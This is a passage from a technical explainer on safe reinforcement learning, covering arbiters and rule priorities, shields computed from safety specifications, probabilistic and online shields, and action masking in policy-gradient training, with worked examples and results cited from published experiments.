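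The mark specifies only that the task must finish, so the arbiter has to work out how. One method builds a graph of all the program's states and finds those from which a live run is still possible. The arbiter then picks at random among the events that lead to those states. At the crossing, it never sends two maintenance trains before the first freight train, because the one remaining maintenance train can't separate three freight trains. Unlike the repair by hand, this method allows every schedule that meets the requirements.

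The other method turns the program into a Markov decision process. Entering a marked state gives a reward of −1, leaving it gives +1, and all other steps give 0. For each possible event, the arbiter adds the rewards so far to the best discounted return it can get by choosing that event, and allows the event only if the total exceeds −1. If the program enters a marked state and can leave it k steps later, the total is at least −1 + γᵏ, so the arbiter allows the event. If the program can never leave, the total is −1 and the arbiter rejects the event. For programs with one liveness requirement, Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss prove that every live run passes this test and that choosing at random among the allowed events produces a live run with probability 1.

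The random choice matters when a trained policy selects the events instead. The methods can remove events that make finishing impossible and let the policy rank the rest. But a policy that always prefers passenger trains could send them forever, because the freight trains could always finish later. Such a system needs another rule that eventually forces it to send the freight trains, or a policy trained to finish.

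### Learned choices and exhaustive search

Both exact methods need the full graph of states, which can be too large to build. Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss therefore trained a neural network to choose events by trial and error. They tested it on a simplified crossing program with more trains and maintenance railways. Training took a median of 9 seconds for the largest version, which had an estimated 11.6 billion states, while the slowest version took 35 seconds.

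In 2025 tests, Yaacov and colleagues applied the same idea to the pancake program. The blueberry scenario gave a small penalty for waiting and a reward of 1 once the blueberries were in. They compared the learned event selector with an exhaustive search for a valid sequence, using 200 to 500 portions of each mixture and thickness limits from 25 to 100. The learned selector took 15 to 20 seconds in every case, while the search took 123 to 927 seconds. However, the search used at most 0.16 GB of memory, compared with 1.79 GB for the learned selector.

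More portions create more states for the search to visit, but the learned selector's network still receives the same number of variables, with larger values. This advantage would probably shrink in a program with many more variables.

The times also cover a modest task, since training stopped as soon as the selector produced one correct sequence. That doesn't show that the selector would still work if an ingredient ran late. An exhaustive search can also show that no valid sequence exists, but if a learner keeps failing, the programmer can't tell whether the rules conflict or the training was too short.

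### Priorities between rules

Some conflicts arise because a programmer uses a block to express a preference. *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* includes a small program for the Turtlebot robot. One scenario requests "forward" when the way ahead is clear, and another requests "left" and blocks "forward" when the left side is clear, so that the robot prefers turning left. If a later rule blocks left turns near a staircase, the robot can get stuck even though the way ahead is clear and safe.

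Priorities can express the preference without blocking an action. Both scenarios request their actions, "left" has the higher priority, and the robot goes forward if a rule blocks the turn. The arbiter has to remove blocked events before it compares priorities, as it does in Taki. A sample arbiter in *Alter Event Selection Algorithm*, a page of the BPjs documentation, instead picks the scenario with the top priority first, then reports that no event is available if the rules block everything that scenario requests. With this arbiter, the robot would stop at the staircase again. The page warns about this problem and describes the code as too simple for real use.

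As in the Connect4 program, each priority has to fit with all the others, and mistakes are easy to miss. The tic-tac-toe program in BPjs' *Example* gives 50 to completing a line, 40 to stopping the opponent's line, and 30 or 28 to preventing a fork (a double threat). It gives 35 to taking the center, 20 to corners and 10 to sides. The text describes the center, corner and side rules as having the lowest priorities of the playing rules, but 35 is higher than both fork values, which nobody could spot by reading the center rule alone. The discrepancy probably does no harm, because somebody has usually taken the center before a fork can develop.

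In the pancake program, a few priorities would solve the blueberry problem if all the ingredients were ready. The programmer could rank blueberries above both mixtures, and wet portions above dry ones. The wet portions then keep the batter thin, and the blueberries go in as soon as the rules allow. If another programmer later ranks dry portions above wet ones, the thickness never drops below zero and the blueberries never go in, even though no block has changed.

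## Computing a shield from a safety specification

Most of the rules so far block an action because of what it does right away, such as starting a job that doesn't exist. Other actions are harmless when they happen but make harm unavoidable later. For example, suppose a car drives toward a wall at speed v, with d free cells in between. At each step it speeds up by 1, keeps its speed or slows down by 1, and then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of free cells left.

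A rule that looks only one step ahead blocks every action that causes a crash in that step. At d = 4 and v = 2, this rule lets the car accelerate. The speed rises to 3, the car moves three cells, and one free cell remains. The car will now crash even if it brakes, because braking lowers its speed only to 2 and it would need two free cells. The rule blocks all three actions at this point, but it is too late to prevent the crash.

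When the car brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0. These add up to v(v − 1)/2 cells, so it can stop in time only if

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

Accelerating at d = 4, v = 2 leads to d = 1, v = 3, where the car needs three free cells. The rule therefore has to block this acceleration, although it causes no crash on that step. Keeping the speed leads to d = 2, v = 2, where the car needs only one free cell. Accelerating from speed 2 becomes safe at d = 6, because the car then has exactly the three free cells it needs.

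For most systems nobody can derive such a formula by hand, so the software that computes a shield finds the limits by searching backward from the states in which the system has crashed.

### Removing the losing states

The search first removes every state in which all actions lead to a crash. It then removes every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a state it has already removed, and it repeats this until a round removes nothing. For the car, the rounds remove these numbers of free cells:

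| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | d ≥ 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | d ≥ 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | d ≥ 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | d ≥ 6 |

The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action if it leads to a state in this region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, since otherwise a round would have removed it. If the system starts inside the region, the shield therefore never blocks every action. If the search removes the starting state, no shield exists, and the engineers learn this before deployment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends relaxing the requirement in that case, if possible.

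The word "winning" comes from game theory. The method treats control as a game between two players. The controller picks the actions, and the environment picks everything the controller can't determine, such as the wind. Engineers call it a safety game because the controller wins by staying out of unsafe states forever. The search now removes a state if, for every action the controller can take, the environment has a reply that leads to a crash or a removed state.

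Suppose the car may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. At d = 4, v = 2, keeping the speed may now leave only one free cell. The state d = 1, v = 2 is losing, because braking to speed 1 could take two cells. The shield therefore also blocks keeping the speed and allows only braking. It does this no matter how rarely the car slides, because the game has no probabilities.

### From a requirement in logic to a shield

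Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought this method to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; conference version 2018). They start from a specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step, and X p that p holds at the next step.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. In logic, most of this reads

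G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

and a mirror-image fourth part covers closed valves that open. Alshiekh and colleagues also supply an abstraction, which is a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. In this model, between 1 and 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liters flow out. The software then takes four steps:

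1. It translates the specification into a safety automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state when the run breaks the specification. For the tank, the automaton has to remember how long ago the valve switched.
2. It pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the model. The pairs are the states of the game, and the tank's game has 602 of them.
3. It removes losing states until only the winning region W is left. In each round of the game, the environment picks an observation l, here the water level, and the controller picks an action a. The function δ(g, l, a) gives the state that follows g.
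4. It reads off the allowed actions. In state g, after observation l, they are {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 liters, and when the level gets too low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. Both limits are computed from the specification. If the valve opens at 93 liters, it has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 liters, which brings the tank to 99. If it closes at 4 liters, the tank can lose 3 liters before the valve may open again.

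Some shields also protect liveness requirements. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the winning region for GR(1), a part of temporal logic that can require a system to reach certain goals repeatedly. Its shield blocks actions that could trap the system in a loop that never visits one of the goals. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) show that a policy will reach a goal that stays reachable if the policy is "fair", meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A policy that gives every allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair, but a greedy one may not be. Fairness doesn't limit how long the policy takes to reach the goal.

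### A list beforehand or a correction afterwards

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of the allowed actions before it chooses. In behavioral programming, this would be a scenario that blocks everything not on the list. A post-shield waits for the proposed action, lets it through if it is allowed, and otherwise replaces it. (Some papers use "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" for shields during and after training instead.)

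A post-shield also works with a finished policy that outputs a single action and can't be modified. The shield's designer has to decide what replaces a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues use the policy's highest-ranked safe action if it supplies a ranking, and otherwise an arbitrary but fixed safe action for each situation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the simpler option of using one fixed action, such as braking or doing nothing, in all situations. This works for the car, because braking is allowed everywhere in its winning region, but not for the tank, where opening the valve at 95 liters risks an overflow and closing it at 2 liters risks running dry.

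Either way, the shield should interfere as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that theirs blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of a violation that no later choice could rule out. A shield could not safely allow more actions without more information about the environment. For example, if the tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.5 liters per second, opening the valve at 94 liters is harmless, but the shield blocks it because the model allows for an inflow of 2.

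The proof also covers only which actions the shield blocks, and two shields that block the same actions can differ a lot in how well the actions they substitute serve the task. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) replace a blocked action with the nearest allowed one and describe choosing the best replacement as an open problem.

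### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of simulated task, and the shields they timed took two seconds or less to compute. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions without hitting walls. In one, it also had to avoid a moving opponent, and in the other, it could stay on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps. In another task, a car learned to drive around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. Its shield only required information about which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

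In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shield didn't change the game score, and the submarine never broke either rule. In the water tank, agents reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

These results show that the method works when the model is accurate, which was easy to arrange in simulation. The grid-world models were exact. In Seaquest, the policy received only the screen image, but the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator's memory. A real submarine would need sensors to measure these.

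### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield without probabilities treats a rare slide on the road like a certain one. If every action carries some tiny risk, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. Probabilistic shields therefore compute how likely each action is to end badly. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within h steps. It is 1 for unsafe states, and for the others it follows from

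x₀(s) = 0, xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where T is the transition probability and the sum runs over all next states s′. The shield allows an action if, once the system has taken it, this lowest probability is at most a threshold ε. The limit of h steps is there because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if the system takes it often enough.

Suppose the car slides in 5% of its moves. At d = 4, v = 2, braking carries no risk and accelerating makes a crash certain. If the car keeps its speed, it crashes only if it slides on both this move and the next, with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A shield with a crash-probability threshold of 1% lets the car keep its speed, while a threshold of 0 gives the strict shield from before.

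*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar comparison for a delivery drone in a simulated city, where wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. Thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It earned more reward this way than with the zero threshold or with no shield.

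A fixed threshold can still block every action in a dangerous state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

with δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action is always allowed, so there are no deadlocks. But if the safest action has no risk at all, as with the braking car, any δ above 0 blocks everything that has some.

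Jansen and colleagues tested this on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behavior from observation, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. The table covers 300 training games per maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
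| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer. The learner had only three inputs, which described the nearest dot and any nearby ghost, so a stronger learner would probably have gained less from the shield.

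### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the total

The total risk can exceed 1% even with a threshold of 1% per decision. The car's shield allows the 0.25% risk every time the situation comes up, and over 400 such approaches the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. The shield calculates the risk of each action by assuming that the car will take the safest available actions from then on, but the policy may take the next risk too.

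Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can keep every policy within a risk limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Their argument can be illustrated with two rooms, which are added here. A coin toss sends a robot to room 1 or room 2, and each room has a harmless action and a deadly one. The total risk may be at most 50%. A policy that takes the deadly action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both has a 100% risk. The shield's only information is which room the robot is in, not what the policy would have done in the other. Allowing the deadly action in both rooms therefore lets the last policy break the limit, while blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

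A shield with a risk limit between 0 and 1 therefore can't always stay within the limit and also avoid interfering with acceptable policies. With a limit of exactly 0, it can do both, as Alshiekh and colleagues' shields do.

Heck and colleagues keep the safety guarantee but give the policy less freedom. Their shield first allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of past decisions and permits a logged decision if even the worst policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, the shield gives the permission to the room that comes first in the log. The table shows three tests with policies that ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed.

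| Task and risk limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Threshold shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |

The threshold shield either blocked as much as the zero-risk shield or blocked nothing and exceeded the permitted risk. The log-based shield used all of the permitted risk and allowed more actions than the zero-risk shield in all three tests. However, it needed a lot of data, typically around 40,000 construction steps, before it stopped improving much. It also has to track the run's history, because an action that is acceptable in a given state after a cautious start may be unacceptable there after a risky one.

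### The growth of the state space

The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes. Ten objects that can each be in 100 positions have 10²⁰ joint positions.

The most effective way to reduce the number of states is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The shield for PAC-MAN doesn't need to track which dots the player has eaten, and leaving them out reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². Jansen and colleagues also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. Verification-guided shielding reduces computation while the system runs by using the shield only where an analysis of the network can't rule out mistakes.

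Another remedy is to compute the shield during operation, and only for states the system is about to reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake can only turn at crossings, so while its snake was in a corridor, the program calculated the risk of each turn at the next crossing, for all the moves the other snake might make. Calculating up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but 20 steps took up to about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there.

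A trained snake with a 15-step shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for a snake that trained and played without one. This comparison overstates the shield's benefit, because both policies received only the distance to the next apple as input, so the unshielded snake could not learn to avoid its opponent.

Könighofer and colleagues note that their method has no guaranteed maximum computation time. If the snake reaches the crossing before the calculation ends, the system needs a safe way to wait. With a short horizon, the system can also enter a situation where every action is dangerous, as happened to the car under the one-step rule.

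### Requirements that change at runtime

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a safety requirement. Corsi and colleagues divide the robot's surroundings into cells. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, and any combination of them may contain obstacles, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible specifications. That is too many to compute a shield for each in advance, and computing a new shield from scratch at every step is slow.

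They instead compute one shield per cell in advance, assuming that cell contains an obstacle. At runtime, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and allows only the actions that all of them allow. This alone can cause a deadlock. Suppose a corridor forks and the robot can't reverse. If only one branch is blocked, the robot can safely enter the corridor, so the shield for each obstacle allows it to enter. But if both branches are blocked, the robot would be trapped. The program therefore removes losing states again after combining the shields. This is faster than computing a new shield from scratch because the individual shields have already excluded many actions.

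The advance computation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Corsi and colleagues then tested 70 random navigation problems on each of three grids. Updates took an average of between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the simulated robot made a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would need faster updates or have to wait for them.

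The program also treats the edge of the visible area as a wall, because the robot could otherwise run into something just beyond the range of its sensors. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the program keeps using the old one, which still guarantees a safe path within the area it was computed for. The proof requires that obstacles don't move. The robots never collided with anything, but some got permanently stuck.

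### What the guarantee assumes

A shield without probabilities guarantees that the system never reaches a forbidden state, whatever the policy proposes and however long it runs. This guarantee holds if the system starts in the winning region, always executes an allowed action on time, and never changes in a way the model excludes. The shield must also correctly identify the system's current state. A probabilistic shield also needs correct probabilities, or at least estimates that are not too low.

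If the car's brakes sometimes fail to slow it down, the formula d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 is wrong. At d = 3 and v = 3, the shield relies on braking. If the brakes fail once, the car moves three cells, still has speed 3, and hits the wall on the next step.

A further weakness of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield is that it stops blocking actions once the environment does something the model excludes. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their game treats any departure from it as an automatic win for the controller, and every action from that state counts as winning. An engineer who expects the model to fail occasionally should detect these departures and switch to a fallback action.

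The model doesn't have to be exact if the only requirement is to avoid certain states. Carr and colleagues prove that it may then contain transitions that never happen in reality, as long as it includes all those that do. The probabilities don't matter. Engineers can therefore include transitions they are unsure about, though the shield will then block more actions. If the system must also reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, because an imaginary one could make an unreachable goal look reachable.

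When the transitions are unknown, software can estimate them from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) alternates between runs that enlarge the set of states considered safe and separate runs that certify it. The shield works only inside the certified set, and the program stops or resets the run if the system leaves it. This works in a simulator or a laboratory, but not for a car on a road, which can't be reset.

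### When the shield can't see the whole state

Suppose the car's distance sensor can be off by one cell in either direction. A reading of 3 then means the true distance is 2, 3 or 4. At speed 2, keeping the same speed is safe at a distance of three cells but not two, so the shield has to block that action.

The shield can rule out more distances by also using earlier readings. If the previous reading was 6, the true distance was 5, 6 or 7. The car then moved two cells, so the distance must now be 3, 4 or 5. Combined with the new reading, this leaves only 3 and 4, so the shield can let the car keep its speed.

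Carr and colleagues generalize this to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the system's observations may not reveal the state. Their shield tracks the set of states the system could be in and allows an action only if every set that could result is still winning. Updating the set requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

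The search is difficult because it now runs over sets of states, and a grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ nonempty sets of possible positions. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts and computes a smaller shield for each. Four quadrants of 16 cells have about 262,000 sets in total, not counting the neighboring cells that each quadrant's model must include so that the robot can cross safely. This method produced shields for environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

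A shield that tracks a set of possible states can handle sensors with known limits, but not a camera system that misclassifies a truck as open sky. If the true state isn't in the set, the guarantee no longer applies. Hand-written rules have the same weakness, since a rule against selecting empty queue slots fails if the program misreports which slots are empty.

### What people still have to write

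An engineer who writes rules by hand states which actions to block in which situations. Software can work this out and produce a shield if the engineer instead specifies what must never happen and provides a model of how the environment behaves. If a stronger pump fills the water tank at up to 3 liters per second, the engineer changes one number in the model, and the new shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 90 liters instead of 93. A hand-written rule with the 93-liter limit would not change, and the tank could overflow.

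Shields are most useful when actions have delayed effects that are hard to work out and the environment is simple enough to model. A shield is not worth computing for the rule against empty slots in DeepRM, because the mistake causes harm immediately and a single line of code is easier to check than a model of the whole cluster. The braking rule is also short enough to write by hand once somebody has worked out the formula.

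Neither approach prevents violations of a requirement that nobody thought of. The tank's specification has no temperature requirement, so its shield would let the water go cold.

Engineers can combine a computed shield with hand-written rules, but a rule added separately can block the only action the shield allows. Suppose someone decides that hard braking damages the cargo and adds a rule against slowing down from speed 3. At d = 3, v = 3, braking is the only safe action, so the rule leaves the car with no safe action. Engineers can avoid this by including the rule in the search, which then treats every action the rule blocks as a loss. A car at speed 3 could never slow down, so the search removes every state with a speed of 3 or more, and the new shield keeps the car at speed 2 or below.

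## Masking forbidden actions inside the network's output

Once a shield or a set of hand-written rules has listed the allowed actions, the program has to make the policy choose from that list. If the network outputs one score per action, the program usually does this with an action mask. It overwrites the scores of the forbidden actions with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. It can't delete those outputs because the network's number of outputs is fixed.

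Suppose the scores for three actions are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a rule forbids the first action, masking changes its score to −100,000,000, which makes its probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The other two probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269, in the same ratio as before.

Write m(s, a) = 1 if the rules allow action a in state s and 0 if they forbid it, and z for the scores. The masked probability is then

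π′(a | s) = m(s, a) · exp(z_a) / Σ_b m(s, b) · exp(z_b).

If the rules forbid every action, this formula divides zero by zero. A program that overwrites scores with −100,000,000 raises no error. All the scores are equal, so softmax gives every forbidden action the same probability and the system executes one at random. The program should therefore first check that at least one action is allowed.

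### Training through the mask

Policy gradient methods draw an action and compare the result with what the policy usually achieves. If the result was better, they adjust the network's weights to raise the logarithm of that action's probability, and if it was worse, they lower it. With a mask, the logarithm for an allowed action a is

log π′(a | s) = z_a − log Σ exp(z_b),

where the sum runs over the allowed actions only. Its derivative is 1 − π′(a | s) for the score of the chosen action and −π′(b | s) for the score of any other allowed action b. The forbidden scores don't appear in the formula, so their derivative is zero. If the policy in the example draws the second action, the derivatives are:

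| Action | Score | Without a mask | First action masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −0.665 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | +0.755 | +0.269 |
| Third | 0 | −0.090 | −0.269 |

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient computed with the mask applied is a valid policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. The updates therefore improve the network and mask in combination, and the proof does not cover the network without its mask.

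Because of the zero in the last column, training in that state doesn't teach the network that the forbidden action is bad. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training penalizes an allowed action with a poor result more than a forbidden one. A forbidden action's score can still change, and even rise, through updates in other states, because all states share the same weights.

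In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied masking in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One of them, "descend", works only on a staircase. A network trained with a mask gave "descend" a probability of 30% to 50% in states where it was impossible, and only the mask kept the player from trying it.

### Penalties and masks compared

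A post-shield replaces a forbidden action after the network has sampled it, which complicates the update because the executed action differs from the sampled one. With a penalty, the policy has to try a forbidden action to learn that it lowers the reward.

Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masks in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. Each action has eight parts, such as the unit that acts, the type of action and the target. On the largest map this gives about 3 billion combinations, so the network outputs 1,188 scores and the program draws each part separately. The mask covered only the acting unit and the attack target. (Separate masks can't express a rule about a combination, such as "workers may not attack", unless the program draws the unit first and then computes the mask for the action type.)

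Usually only two units on the map could act, so larger maps had more invalid choices. The researchers trained each version four times for 500,000 steps and tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point per invalid action. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Map | Chance that a random choice of unit is valid | Return with the best penalty | Return with the mask | Return with the mask removed after training |
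|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, most penalized agents learned to avoid invalid units but not to gather resources. Agents given the harshest penalty earned nothing even on the smallest map, probably because it discouraged them from trying anything. Masked agents solved the task after 9% of training on the smallest map and 18% on the largest.

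Agents whose mask was removed after training still gathered some resources, but on the largest map they picked an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. The game discards invalid actions, so these mistakes only wasted time. If the mask had been there to prevent crashes, one mistake could have ended the run.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a shortcut that draws actions with the mask but computes the gradient without it (the third column of the earlier table). Its return matched or beat that of the correct version on three of the four maps. But the policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map the agents needed 49% of the training to solve the task.

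### Why training without a mask loses rare actions

These experiments are small by current standards, and they don't explain why agents without a mask do so badly. Zabounidis and colleagues found one cause. Early in training, a Craftax player almost never stands on a staircase, so "descend" almost always fails, and each failure lowers the network's score for that action. Because the network uses the same weights for every state, the score also falls for staircases the player hasn't reached yet.

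They prove a limit for networks whose scores are linear in a fixed description of the state. If all n actions start out equally likely, the probability of "descend" at an unvisited staircase is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where K is the total by which earlier updates have lowered its score there. With 43 actions, a K of 5.5 is enough to push the probability below 0.01%.

The proof doesn't cover networks that also learn their representation of the state, as real ones do, but the measurements are consistent with its result. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it was between 50% and 100%.

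The unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion steps, masks improved the final Craftax score by only 4% to 13%, depending on the type of network, and they made little difference in a simpler version of the game. The huge gap in µRTS is therefore probably due in part to the short training.

For cases where a mask is available in the simulator but not on the real machine, Zabounidis and colleagues train extra outputs that predict which actions are allowed, giving more weight to errors that would change the policy's choices. Their best Craftax network scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one, about the same as the 43.9 of a network trained without masks. The predictions were 99% accurate, but with 43 actions to judge at every step, this could still mean an error every two or three steps, which is tolerable in a game that ignores invalid actions but not for a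 safety rule.

### Masks for continuous actions

A motor's thrust has infinitely many possible values, so the program can't mask them one by one. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe three alternatives:

- A ray mask shrinks the whole range of actions toward the center of the allowed region.
- A generator mask has the network choose coordinates inside the allowed region, which the program converts into an action.
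- A distributional mask cuts off the part of the policy's probability curve that lies outside the region and scales up the rest.

Suppose thrust can range from 0 to 1 and only values up to 0.8 are safe. The center of the safe range is c = 0.4. The ray mask turns a proposed thrust a into

a′ = c + (distance from c to the edge of the safe range / distance from c to the edge of the full range) · (a − c),

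with both distances measured in the direction of a. A proposal of 1.0 becomes 0.8, and 0.7 becomes 0.6 even though 0.7 was already safe. Projection would leave 0.7 alone but turn both 0.9 and 1.0 into 0.8. Small changes to a proposal above 0.8 then have no effect, so some learning algorithms get no gradient there. The ray mask avoids this because different proposals always lead to different actions.

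The table compares masks with a program that replaces each forbidden action with a random allowed one. It gives average returns after training, over ten runs per trained model.

| Task | Share of actions allowed | No rule | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
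| Quadrotor in 2D | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot with a power limit | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

Masks clearly beat replacement in the first and last tasks and made little difference for the quadrotors. Random replacement is a weak baseline, though, and projection might have done better. The agent without a rule did badly at walking because every breach of the power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, it did slightly better than the agent with the ray mask.

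On the walking robot, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with no rule, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out.

The distributional mask is the method most similar to the masked softmax, but its gradient is harder to compute because the sum over allowed actions becomes an integral over the allowed region. The 2024 version treated that integral as a constant, the same shortcut that made updates erratic in µRTS. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) instead approximates the region with a box, for which the integral has a simple formula. In two obstacle-avoidance tasks, agents with the shortcut struggled or failed to learn, while the best of the new versions did well. Results for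 a quadrotor were mixed, and the shortcut was slightly better in one comparison.

The newer method also works when the allowed region has separate parts, such as steering left or right of an obstacle but not straight at it. The program picks one part according to its probability and then draws an action from it. The ray and generator masks work only with a single region without gaps or dents.

### Masks written by a language model

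In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write the rules behind the masks. ChatGPT-5 fills in a template for a behavior tree, a structure from robotics that splits a task into subtasks and checks at every step which one is due. Each subtask gets a mask for approaching an object and another for handling it, along with formulas that determine when each mask applies.

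In one test, an agent has to fetch a key from one of six rooms, unlock a door and reach a goal. On the way to the key room, the agent can only turn and move forward because the mask blocks all other actions. When the agent is next to the room's door, the mask replaces "forward" with "toggle", which opens the door. If the agent later drops the key, the tree returns to the earlier subtask and its masks.

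The solver Z3 checks the formulas against a model of the game over 25 steps. ChatGPT-5 first wrote that the door subtask was complete when the door was open. Z3 found that this condition didn't stay true, because the game reports no state for a door while the agent stands in the doorway. ChatGPT-5 then corrected the formula. These checks cover when a mask applies, but not whether it allows the actions the agent needs.

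Over four training runs, agents with masks completed the key task at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for agents that had the same tree's rewards but no masks. In a task where a robot arm moves a block to one of two targets, the unmasked version sometimes did better. Potteiger and colleagues say the masks kept the agent from learning a better solution.

### Rules of a game and human judgment

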